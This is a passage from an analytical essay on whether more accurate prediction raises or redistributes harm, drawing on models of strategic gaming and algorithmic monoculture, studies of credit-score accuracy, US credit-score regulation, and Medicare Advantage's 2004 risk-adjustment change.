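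The lender responds by raising the bar to 0.75. Only people whose true chance is at least 0.5 now find it worthwhile to reach the bar, so the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted and is again right 75 percent of the time. But an applicant with a chance of 0.6, who would have got the loan under the old bar without spending anything, must now spend 60 percent of the loan's value on polishing her record.

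Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average amount that people who would repay would have to spend to qualify, including those who would give up instead. In the example, it rises from 17 percent of the loan's value to 56 percent. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, any increase in the lender's accuracy above that of the original bar also increases the social burden.

The burden also falls unevenly. If improving a record costs one group 50 percent more than another, and the groups are otherwise identical, the gap between their burdens in the example grows from 8 to 28 percent of the loan's value as the bar rises. The gap also widens with the bar when one group's good borrowers start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, which are statistical scores and not AI. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower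 scores than white borrowers who repaid. The score distributions are real, but the cost of raising a score by one point is assumed, so the exercise shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

The lender can also take a middle course between ignoring gaming and doing everything to prevent it. Any bar between 0.5 and 0.75 trades some accuracy for a lower burden, and Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice will usually lie in this range. The model also leaves out the possibility that a lender losing money to unchecked gaming would charge all its borrowers more, in which case honest applicants would pay for the lack of robustness instead.

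Applicants often improve their records by making real changes rather than by gaming the system. Someone who pays off a debt, for example, is a safer borrower. Better prediction can weaken or strengthen her reason for paying it off, and *Data and Incentives* (Liang and Madsen, 2020) shows that the effect depends on what the additional data reveal.

In their model, a borrower's record is the sum of her underlying reliability, her effort and her luck. Suppose that reliability and luck vary equally across borrowers, and that each borrower maximises the bank's opinion of her minus half the square of her effort. A bank that sees only Alice's record will put a weight of one half on it, because half the variation in records is luck. Each unit of effort therefore raises the bank's opinion of her by half a unit, so she chooses an effort of 0.5.

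Suppose the bank learns from other data that Bob has the same reliability as Alice. His record is then as informative about her reliability as her own, so the weight on her record falls to one third, and so does her effort. If the bank instead learns that Alice and Bob had the same luck, perhaps because the same factory closure hit both, it can use Bob's record to estimate that luck and subtract it from Alice's record. Her record then becomes more informative about her reliability, so its weight rises to two thirds and she works harder.

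| What the bank knows | Weight on Alice's record | Alice's effort | Variance of the bank's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's record only | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| Bob has the same reliability | 1/3 | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| Bob had the same luck | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1/3 |

Both kinds of data improve the forecast equally, so a rule that measured only accuracy would treat them alike, even though their effects on welfare differ. If a monopolist sets the terms, data about shared circumstances raise social welfare and data about shared reliability lower it. If the terms stay fixed, data about shared reliability reduce both consumers' welfare and society's. Data about shared circumstances also leave consumers worse off, because effort is a burden to them, but society as a whole gains if the group is small. When lenders compete on terms, however, sharing either kind of data among them benefits consumers.

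People can direct their effort well only if they know what the score rewards. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, modelled applicants who cannot see the scoring rule and try to infer it from friends who applied earlier, so different communities form different ideas of the rule. Even if the rule's designer wants to raise everyone's true quality as much as possible, the quality of some groups can fall. The groups can all improve at once if, for example, they find it about equally hard to improve. Publishing the rule would remove the guesswork but also help anyone who wants to game it.

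### Shared models

Firms respond to better prediction by adopting it, often from the same supplier. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of firms' decisions even when it is more accurate than what each firm used before.

In their main model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Social welfare is the total value of the people hired.

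Suppose human staff and an algorithm each rank three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0, with some errors. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 for the staff and by 2.15 for the algorithm. The staff then put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm 59 percent. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
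|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They end up with 6.17 each, compared with 6.21 if both had relied on their staff. The firm that hires first gains from the better ranking, but the firm that hires second loses more than the first gains, because it has to take the runner-up from the same list, whose mistakes the first firm has already acted on. With separate rankings, a strong candidate whom one firm overlooks still has a good chance with the other.

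The loss is small and occurs only within a narrow range of accuracy, in this example when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range the firms don't both adopt the algorithm, and above it the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the shared mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4 percent in a case with three candidates and a different pattern of errors. With three firms and four candidates, they found an average of 0.551 per firm with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Sharing the algorithm makes no difference under some error patterns and can help under others.

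Later work has mostly found the danger to be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to welfare in that market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues, using simulations of two hiring markets as support, that the losses are modest if firms can choose whether to share. It is responding to Peng and Garg's suggestion that sharing could be arbitrarily worse than independent judgement. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically if firms consider their rivals' likely choices instead of just following the ranking.

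These results concern the average quality of hires. The harm may be much larger for someone whom a shared model misjudges, because every employer or lender that uses the model will turn her down for the same reason. Testing each system's accuracy separately cannot detect either problem.

### Competing models

Firms can also make the same predictions without sharing anything. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) models firms that compete for users by predicting what each user needs. Each user chooses a firm that predicts her needs correctly, if there is one, and picks at random among firms that do equally well.

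Suppose there are three firms, and 60 percent of users need answer 1 while 40 percent need answer 0. If the firms know nothing else about the users, the best any single model can do is answer 1 for everyone, which is wrong 40 percent of the time. But the firms won't all do this, because each would get a third of the market and one of them could get 40 percent by switching to 0. Instead, two firms offer 1, one offers 0, and every user finds a firm that gives her the right answer, so users experience an error rate of zero.

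Now suppose better data split the users into two halves, one in which 40 percent need answer 1 and one in which 80 percent do. A single model can now cut its error rate to 30 percent. In the first half, one firm still finds it worthwhile to serve the minority. In the second, the minority is only 20 percent, which is less than the one-third share of the market a firm gets by joining the others. All three firms therefore answer 1 in that half, and no firm serves the users there who need 0, a tenth of the whole population. Each firm's model can be more accurate than before, but the error rate users experience has risen from zero to 10 percent.

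When firms are equally well known and there are two possible answers, they serve a minority only if its share exceeds one divided by the number of firms. With three firms, users in a 34 percent minority all get the right answer, and users in a 33 percent minority all get the wrong one. As the data improve further, the minority shrinks, and with perfect data the error rate returns to zero. With only two equally well-known firms, this jump in errors doesn't occur, and users' errors fall in step with the models' errors.

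Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated competition on a standard collection of small images, using five image-recognition networks of increasing quality. As the networks improved, a single firm's error rate fell, but users' error rate under competition did not.

The model suits services such as music recommendations, where users can try several providers and tell which one is right. It fits lending and insurance less well, because lenders and insurers also choose their customers, and may give a favourable prediction to an applicant they should have refused.

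### Precise advice and shared knowledge

Advice that is accurate for each person can also discourage the learning that everyone depends on. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, divide what people need to know into general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to the profession's knowledge. She benefits from knowing more about the patient, but her contribution to the profession is too small to influence her decision to study the case.

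In the model, AI advice about a particular case reduces the reward for studying it, because extra precision has diminishing returns. Suppose a doctor's judgement of a case is close enough to the truth 68 percent of the time before she studies it. If AI advice makes the judgement four times as precise, it will be close enough 95 percent of the time. Studying can then improve her chances by at most 5 percentage points instead of 32, so she studies less.

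General knowledge also goes out of date. In the model, X measures how precise it is, and the next generation inherits X′:

1/X′ = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much each unit of effort adds to general knowledge, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If effort falls, the next generation inherits less general knowledge. Knowledge of a particular case is then worth less to them, so they have less reason to study, and general knowledge falls further.

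More accurate advice cannot immediately make the people who receive it worse off, since they adjust their effort to suit themselves, so the loss falls on later generations. Welfare therefore generally rises with the precision of AI advice up to a point and then falls, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making the advice less precise. In the extreme case, which they call knowledge collapse, general knowledge disappears and precise advice about each case becomes useless because nobody can make sense of it.

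General knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply when the reward falls. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost of effort e at e^α/α and show that a society with very little general knowledge slides towards collapse only if α − 1 is less than one quarter. Near collapse, a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by 1/(α − 1) percent, so the condition is met only if effort falls by more than 4 percent, which is a demanding requirement. If people respond less strongly, more accurate advice still shrinks the stock of general knowledge but doesn't wipe it out.

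Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the original paper does not estimate how much less people study when advice improves, although its most alarming result depends on this. Professional norms, curiosity or an employer's rules may keep people studying even when advice is good. Kallel and El Louadi also argue that people may put the effort they save into harder problems, whose solutions add to general knowledge. If people did this systematically, the mechanism would fail.

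The basic model also assumes that AI neither discovers general knowledge nor helps to spread it. That is hard to reconcile with AI's role in designing new proteins, which Acemoglu and colleagues mention, and they relax the assumption in extensions of the model. Similar results hold if AI also pools human knowledge better or generates new data that are an imperfect substitute for human effort, though in the second case some general knowledge always remains. Better pooling on its own always raises welfare, so the danger comes from precise advice about individual cases.

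Another objection is that the people in the model live for one period and are all alike. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including overlapping generations, in which older people pass on what they know, would change the paper's main results about stability.

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. According to Kallel and El Louadi, questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The model predicts this decline in public knowledge, but programmers may also have moved these discussions to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count them.

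Some harms of accurate advice do not depend on a shared stock of knowledge. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model workers whose skill grows with practice, and find that more AI assistance can reduce long-run productivity because workers practise less. They cite a randomised trial of software developers learning a new programming library, in which those with AI assistance were not significantly more productive and scored 17 percent lower on a later test of their understanding. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions themselves kept their skills.

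Advice can even worsen a single decision by discouraging people from checking. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm*, consider a doctor who receives AI advice and then decides whether to pay for further tests. If the patient can be in only two possible conditions, accurate advice never makes treatment decisions worse on average, but with three conditions it can. In their example, treatment helps patients in a mild or a severe condition and harms those in a third. The doctor would be uncertain enough to order tests without advice, but the advice may make her confident enough to skip them and miss information that would have changed the treatment. Her patients may then be worse off, though she is not, because she saves the cost of testing.

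Chen and colleagues also show that whenever such harm is possible, the advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. In the knowledge model, welfare first rises and then falls, so a level of accuracy that protects shared knowledge could also lead doctors to skip the tests they most need.

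## Estimates from loan records: who gains when credit scores improve

Lenders record who repays, so credit is a good place to test how better prediction affects people. A credit score predicts how likely someone is to fall seriously behind on a loan, usually by 90 days or more. To estimate the effect of a better score, researchers train an older kind of model and a newer one on the same past loans and test both on loans left out of the training data. They then put each set of predictions into a model of lenders' decisions, which simulates whether each borrower is approved and, in some studies, at what interest rate. The estimated effect is the difference between the two sets of simulated outcomes.

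No real lender changes its behavior in such a study, so the estimate of who gains depends on how the researchers assume lenders would respond. If they assume that lenders compete until they break even, borrowers receive the savings from better prediction. A real lender with few rivals might keep those savings, or use the same data to identify borrowers who will accept a high rate. The simulations also leave out borrowers who make their records look better in response to a new score, and past loans don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. To observe lenders' real responses, researchers need a real change in what lenders know, such as Chile's deletion of default records. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* treats that deletion as a possible gain for defaulters at the expense of the non-defaulters pooled with them.

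### Machine learning and American mortgages

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) uses about 9.4 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013 to compare logit with a random forest. Logit is a standard formula that adds up weighted facts about the borrower and the loan, and a random forest is a machine-learning method that averages the results of many decision trees. Lenders may not use race to set terms, so the researchers left it out of the main models but used it afterwards to see which groups had gained.

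The random forest predicted defaults somewhat better. Any such improvement produces losers as well as winners, because a better model spreads its predictions out around the old ones. If the old model gives 100 people a 2 percent risk of default and is right on average, a new model can put some at 1 percent and others at 3 percent, but it can't show that they are all safer. Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to be among the winners.

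In a simulated market of competing lenders, slightly more people got a mortgage under machine learning, and the gaps in approval rates between racial groups narrowed a little. But the gaps in interest rates widened. Rates also varied more within each group, most of all among Black and Hispanic borrowers, so two Black borrowers whom the old model treated alike could get quite different offers under the new one.

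A better model could have these effects in two ways. One is flexibility, the ability to fit the true relationship between a borrower's circumstances and default. Suppose default risk is 9 percent for low earners, 2 percent for middle earners and 1 percent for high earners, with equal numbers in each group. A model that can only fit a straight line will predict 8, 4 and 0 percent. A flexible model corrects all three figures, which raises the predicted risk of low earners and halves that of middle earners. A racial group with many low earners then loses on average, even though the model has no information about race.

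The other is what the paper calls triangulation, in which a model infers a characteristic it was not given. For example, some combination of loan size, income and location might be much more common among Black borrowers. If Black borrowers default more often for reasons missing from the data, the model can attribute that extra risk to the combination, and everyone with that combination pays more.

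Fuster and colleagues also gave race to the models directly, to test whether the random forest did better mainly because it could infer a borrower's race. If so, a simpler model given race should perform nearly as well. It didn't, and they attribute the changes in rates mainly to the random forest's flexibility. A ban on using race, or close substitutes for it, would therefore leave most of the effect in place.

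### Noisy scores

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) reach a more hopeful conclusion about accuracy. They linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to property records and estimates of race and income, and studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score. To learn about people who were refused a mortgage, they looked at whether those people later fell behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards.

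The score ranked applicants less accurately within some groups than others. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7 percent lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

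Better algorithms did not close the gap. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models, including machine-learning ones, on 219 facts from each credit file. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving each group equal weight in the training data made much difference. Differences in the length, variety and default history of files explained about half the gap. For example, the AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts, against 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Much of the rest of the gap concerned people with no default on file, perhaps because their incomes are less stable and a first default is harder to predict.

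They then estimated the losses this noise causes. To learn how lenders decide borderline applications, they used the periodic examinations that check whether banks serve poorer neighbourhoods. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, and the default rate on the extra loans shows how risky the applicants near the cut-off are. In the resulting model, the noise in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. About 35 percent of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with over 50 percent of others.

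When Blattner and Nelson simulated scores that were equally precise for both groups, approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which removed about half the approval gap. Nearly half of that rise came from lenders no longer refusing applicants who were good risks. Approvals of low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, partly because a more precise score also identified people whom lenders had approved by mistake. The statistical evidence for this estimate is also weaker.

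These figures leave out interest rates, because the model covers only approval and refusal. They also count applicants as refused if they took out no mortgage in the next three quarters, though some of them will have changed their minds.

### Why both results can hold

Fuster and colleagues change the algorithm but use the same data. Blattner and Nelson instead consider what would happen if the same algorithm had better data about people whose credit files contain the least information. They say that more advanced prediction technology alone cannot solve the problem they describe.

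The studies also look at people in different positions. Suppose lenders refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 12 percent, and a better score splits 100 similar-looking applicants in half.

| Old prediction for all 100 | New predictions | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% for half, 15% for half | 100 | 50 |
| 14% | 9% for half, 19% for half | 0 | 50 |

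The improvement in accuracy is the same size in both rows. It takes loans away from people who had been grouped with better risks and gives loans to people who had been grouped with worse ones. Most minority applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data were in the second group, since most of them got no mortgage. Fuster and colleagues studied mortgages that lenders had already granted, so nearly all their borrowers had little to gain in approval, and the losses came as higher interest rates.

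Approvals rose slightly in Fuster and colleagues' simulation, so Blattner and Nelson misdescribe the paper when they cite an earlier version of it as a warning that machine learning can reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups.

### Newer work on models and thresholds

Later research is more optimistic about algorithms. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used credit score with a machine-learning model of default and found that the score misclassified the risk of many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model performed better on poor data, which raised the rankings of young, low-income and minority borrowers.

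This result is hard to reconcile with Blattner and Nelson's finding that better models barely helped. The difference may come partly from the population, because they studied mortgage applicants, while a general model of consumer default also covers people who never apply for a mortgage. It also matters that standing is relative, so when young borrowers move up the ranking, others move down. The result does not directly conflict with Fuster and colleagues' findings, because their baseline was their own simple formula, not a commercial score.

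A lender can also use the gains from a better model to pay for a fairer rule. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *One threshold doesn't fit all*, studied lower-income neighbourhoods, where people who would repay are less likely to get credit than equally creditworthy people elsewhere. Machine learning identified more good borrowers everywhere, but on its own it left the gap in place, according to the Philadelphia Fed's summary of the research, *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*.

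The remedy was a lower cut-off for lower-income areas. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people who would repay, a single cut-off approves 800 in richer areas and 700 in poorer ones. Lowering the cut-off in poorer areas until it also approves 800 closes the gap, but it also approves more people who will default. An earlier version of the study, *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, warned that this could hurt those borrowers as well as lenders' profits. The revised study found that the extra cost to lenders was smaller than their gain from moving to machine learning. A lender could therefore make both changes and still earn more than before, but an accuracy rule gives it a reason to adopt only the machine-learning model.

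When predictions are noisy, some lenders may guard against inaccurate decisions by sending uncertain cases to a person for review. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people with short or patchy files, whose data is the noisiest, would then face more delays and secondary checks, or get no decision from the system at all.

### Rules that push lenders towards accuracy

The clearest accuracy rule in American lending applies to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. A 2018 law requires them to consider a credit score's integrity, reliability and accuracy before they approve it (Federal Register, 2019). The federal regulation *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (eCFR, 2019) sets out the detailed requirements. In the first round of applications, a new score had to meet a benchmark that the two companies set. In any later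 round, it must be more accurate than every score they currently require and at least as reliable. The regulation defines reliability as staying accurate through the economic cycle, which amounts to a test of robustness.

This standard rises each time a better score wins approval, whereas Article 15 of the European AI Act requires only an appropriate level of accuracy. The credit score regulation also has safeguards that a requirement for accuracy alone would lack. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must assess a new score's effect on fair lending and access to credit, and weigh its costs and benefits for borrowers and themselves. They may also stop using credit scores. Developers must certify that they used no characteristic based directly on race or another protected trait, or highly correlated solely with one. If Fuster and colleagues are right about flexibility, this certification doesn't address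 the main cause of unequal gains.

The two companies relied for decades on a single older score, Classic FICO, and the new scores are now coming into use. Both approved new scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, draw on 24 months of a borrower's behaviour instead of a snapshot, according to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). This improves the data, which Blattner and Nelson identified as the source of the problem.

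Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began to accept VantageScore 4.0 from selected lenders in April 2026, and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), opened it to all lenders in September (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). That month, 37 percent of applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included the new score (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). By late November, VantageScore's share of the market for mortgages packaged into securities had passed 20 percent (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). At the end of September, neither company yet accepted FICO 10T, but the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, was moving towards adopting it in 2027 (Sinnock, 2026, *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*).

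Officials present the change both as a gain in accuracy and as competition that will cut costs. In FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026), its director, Bill Pulte, predicted that the new models would help millions of people who pay their rent responsibly to qualify for a mortgage. Competition may reduce accuracy, however, because a lender that can submit either score has a reason to submit whichever one earns better terms.

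Evidence on the effects will take time. Nunes (2026), in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*, reported that in July the two companies released past scores for loans from about 2013 to 2025 so that lenders could test the new models. Lenders made those loans while the old score was in force, so anyone who uses the data to estimate who will gain still has to simulate lending under the new models.

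Bank supervisors have loosened their guidance on models. From 2011, American regulators expected banks to test and document the models they relied on. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced that guidance. It still advises banks to compare predictions with outcomes and to adjust or rebuild models that drift. But it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators say they won't criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

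The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are mostly problems for the bank, such as losses and errors in financial statements. It warns that even an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, but it gives banks no particular reason to worry about a model that correctly moves thousands of borrowers to higher rates.

Weaker guidance may change little, because banks lose money on bad predictions and so already have a reason to improve them. This also weakens the objection to accuracy rules, which assumes that the rules cause lenders to adopt more accurate models. If lenders would have adopted machine learning anyway, a rule that requires accuracy is responsible for only a small part of the resulting benefits and harms.

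### More harm, or harm to different people

Fuster and colleagues' results mostly describe a change in who pays, as with the bicycle owners, whose total bill stayed the same. Suppose two borrowers have $200,000 mortgages, with default risks of 1 and 3 percent, and the lender loses 40 percent of the loan in a default. If the lender can't tell them apart, it charges each $1,600 towards expected losses. With an accurate score, it charges the safer borrower $800 and the riskier one $2,400.

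Total harm can still rise in ways that total payments don't measure. The borrower who pays $800 more is likely to be the poorer of the two, and so to be hurt more by the extra payment than the other is helped by the saving. Higher payments also make default more likely. If the higher price raises the riskier borrower's chance of default by a tenth, from 3 to 3.3 percent, and the lower price cuts the safer borrower's by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9 percent, then accurate prices would cause 200 more defaults overall among 100,000 borrowers of each kind. Nobody has observed this in the loan records described here, and the result could reverse if safer borrowers responded more strongly to price.

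Blattner and Nelson's simulation gives the opposite result. With more precise scores for minority applicants, lenders would refuse fewer good borrowers and approve a larger share of the people who now have the least access to mortgages. Applicants whose noisy scores had been too high would lose out, though those who would have defaulted may be better off refused.

Wider lending makes gains and losses harder to count. In the second row of the table above, the improved score raises approvals from none to 50, and at a 9 percent risk four or five of those borrowers will default. Harm from default therefore rises from zero, but about 45 people get a home loan that they will repay. On any ordinary valuation of a mortgage, that benefit outweighs the harm.

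The loan records therefore give little support to the claim that more accurate credit scores raise total harm, but fair evidence that more accurate scores change who bears it. That claim is strongest where lenders already approve nearly everyone and a better model mainly widens the differences in loan prices. Where lenders refuse many good borrowers because they know too little about them, better data probably reduces harm.

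## Medicare's payment formula: a natural experiment in required accuracy

The loan studies had to assume how lenders would respond to better predictions, but in American health insurance, researchers could observe how firms responded. In 2004 the government began replacing a crude formula for predicting people's medical costs with a much better one, because the crude formula led it to overpay private insurers. This is the closest real-world test of the claim that better prediction can raise total harm. The formula is a regression, an ordinary statistical method, not AI. The case also doesn't test the first step of the objection, because the government built the better formula itself instead of ordering firms to build one.

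The main study of the change is *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* by Brown, Duggan and colleagues, a 2011 working paper published in a journal in 2014.

### How Medicare pays private plans

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Since the 1980s, members have been able to join a private plan instead, an option now known as Medicare Advantage. The government pays the plan a fixed amount for each member, however much care that member uses:

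Payment = risk score × county benchmark

The benchmark is roughly what traditional Medicare spends on an average person in the county. A member's risk score is their expected cost relative to the average, so an average member scores 1. With a benchmark of $8,000, the plan receives $4,000 for a member who scores 0.5 and $40,000 for one who scores 5. This is a form of risk adjustment, which regulators also use to move money between insurers to keep insurance pools stable.

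A plan keeps whatever it doesn't spend and bears any loss, so its most profitable members are people who cost less than the formula predicts. Plans must accept every applicant in their area at the same price. But they can influence who applies through their choice of doctors, advertising and extra benefits, such as a free gym membership, which appeals more to some people than to others.

The old formula based payments on age, sex, disability, and whether someone lived in an institution or received Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. A plan received the same payment for two 75-year-old men even if one of them had heart failure. Earlier studies cited by Brown and colleagues found that people who moved to private plans had cost 20 to 37 percent less than similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare.

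The new formula also uses diagnoses, grouping about 15,000 codes into about seventy disease categories, each of which raises the score by a set amount.

| Years | Basis of the risk score | Share of cost variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1999 | Demographic facts | 1% |
| 2000–2003 | Demographic facts, with a 10% weight on hospital diagnoses | 1.5% |
| From 2004 | Demographic facts and diagnoses from hospitals and doctors | 11% |

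A formula that explained 100 percent of the variation in costs would predict everyone's costs exactly. Eleven percent is less poor than it sounds, because accidents and sudden illnesses make much of medical spending unpredictable. But insurers can predict at least 20 to 25 percent of the variation, so the new formula narrowed their advantage over the government without removing it. The government phased the formula in, giving it a weight of 30 percent in 2004, 50 percent in 2005, 75 percent in 2006 and 100 percent from 2007.

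### Why a better formula can leave more room to select

Brown and colleagues illustrate the problem with three groups of equal size. Healthy people cost $5,000 a year, people whose cancer is in remission cost $6,000, and people having chemotherapy cost $13,000. The old formula doesn't distinguish between the groups and pays the average, $8,000, for each person. The new formula accounts for cancer but not for whether it is in remission, so it pays $5,000 for each healthy person and $9,500 for each person with cancer.

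| | Cost of care | Overpayment, old formula | Overpayment, new formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $5,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Cancer in remission | $6,000 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| Chemotherapy | $13,000 | −$5,000 | −$3,500 |

The new formula reduces the average error from $3,333 to $2,333. If everybody joined a private plan, total payments would be the same under both formulas. But a plan that can attract one group will now pursue cancer patients in remission instead of healthy people, and the government's overpayment per member rises from $3,000 to $3,500.

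Finding the cheaper cancer patients is harder than finding healthy people. In the example, it costs the plan $2,000 per member instead of $1,000, so the plan's profit falls from $2,000 to $1,500 even though the government pays more.

A small change to the numbers reverses the result. If the two cancer groups cost $7,000 and $12,000, the payment is still $9,500, but the largest overpayment is $2,500, less than under the old formula. The outcome depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score.

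In Medicare, the higher the score, the more costs vary among people who share it. A plan can't gain more than $3,500 from a member with a score of 0.5, because care can't cost less than nothing. If it could avoid the costliest tenth of people with a score of 5, it would gain more than $9,000 on each of the others.

### What happened after 2004

Private plans did not report their members' costs to the government, so Brown and colleagues studied the bills of people who switched to a private plan from their last year in traditional Medicare. They compared these people with those who stayed, and measured how the difference between the two groups changed after 2003. Their data came from a national survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to medical claims. To make the years comparable, they also calculated the scores that people in earlier years would have had under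 the new formula.

The formula partly achieved its purpose. Before 2004, people who moved to private plans had scores averaging about 0.31 points lower than those who stayed. Afterwards this gap shrank by about a third, so plans were attracting more people with recorded illnesses.

Movers' actual costs, however, had been $2,847 a year lower than those of the people who stayed, and this gap did not shrink after the change. Since movers' scores had risen, they now cost over $1,200 less than predicted. The new formula would have predicted the costs of earlier joiners well, so it would have cut overpayments if the same kinds of people had kept joining.

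One disease category illustrates the new opportunities. The formula grouped breast, prostate and colorectal cancer together, although medical research found that breast cancer cost about $1,900 less per year to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not.

This pattern is consistent with deliberate selection but doesn't prove it. Brown and colleagues say they can't definitively explain how people with low costs for their scores ended up in private plans. Some of the sorting may have happened without any effort from insurers, because sick members were less satisfied with private plans and more likely to leave than healthy members.

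Plans also still had reason to avoid the sickest people, because the new formula underpaid plans by nearly $6,000 for each person in the top 1 percent of scores. Under both the old and new formulas, 77 percent of people cost less than predicted, because a few people run up very large bills.

### Whether overpayment rose

Brown and colleagues made a stronger claim about total cost in their 2011 working paper than in the published version. They estimated that overpayment rose by roughly $1,500 a person after 2003 and totalled $30 billion in 2006, nearly 8 percent of Medicare spending. The $30 billion is the entire overpayment for that year, and only part of it could have resulted from the new formula.

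The published abstract reports only that there is no evidence that overpayments fell on balance. In one of the paper's estimates, overpayments rose by $1,500 to $2,000 for people who joined after 2003 and fell by $700 for the larger group who had joined earlier. The net effect is a small rise with a wide margin of error.

A second estimate uses deaths as a stand-in for costs, because the survey recorded private plan members' deaths but not their bills. These members were less likely to die than people in traditional Medicare with the same score, and this gap widened after 2004. The change implies an extra overpayment of $317 a year per member, just under 4 percent of average spending.

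The published paper also gives a figure of roughly 9 percent, but more than half of that comes from across-the-board increases in government payments to plans. Some of those increases compensated insurers for expected losses under the new formula. They can count as a political cost of the reform, but not as evidence that better prediction led to more selection.

Newhouse and colleagues (2015) reached the opposite conclusion in *How Much Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* Using a much larger data set covering 2001 to 2010, they found that the policy changes had markedly reduced favourable selection, meaning the enrolment of people who cost less than their scores predict.

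The studies cover different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues' data end in 2006, before the new formula was fully phased in. They chose a short period because general payment increases soon became much larger, raising payments to 113 or 114 percent of traditional Medicare's costs in 2007 to 2009. When plans profit from almost everyone, they have less reason to select enrollees, so both studies could be right about their own years. On the total, Newhouse and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because it uses a larger sample and a longer period. The earlier study includes only slightly more than 1,500 people who moved to private plans.

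### Estimates for the 2020s

Selection into private plans persisted. *Medicare Advantage Enrolls Lower-Spending People, Leading to Large Overpayments*, a white paper from the University of Southern California, uses records of everyone in traditional Medicare from 2006 to 2019 to compare spending among people with the same risk score. In 2019, people who then moved to private plans had spent 22 percent less than those who stayed, after adjusting for risk scores. The 15 percent who spent least for their score were twice as likely to move as people in the middle of the spending range for their score.

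People whose costs are unusually low one year tend to cost more the next. The white paper therefore assumes that the gap shrinks by 15 percent a year and excludes anyone who moved before 2015. On these assumptions, selection caused overpayments of $40.9 billion in 2020, or 14.4 percent of payments to plans.

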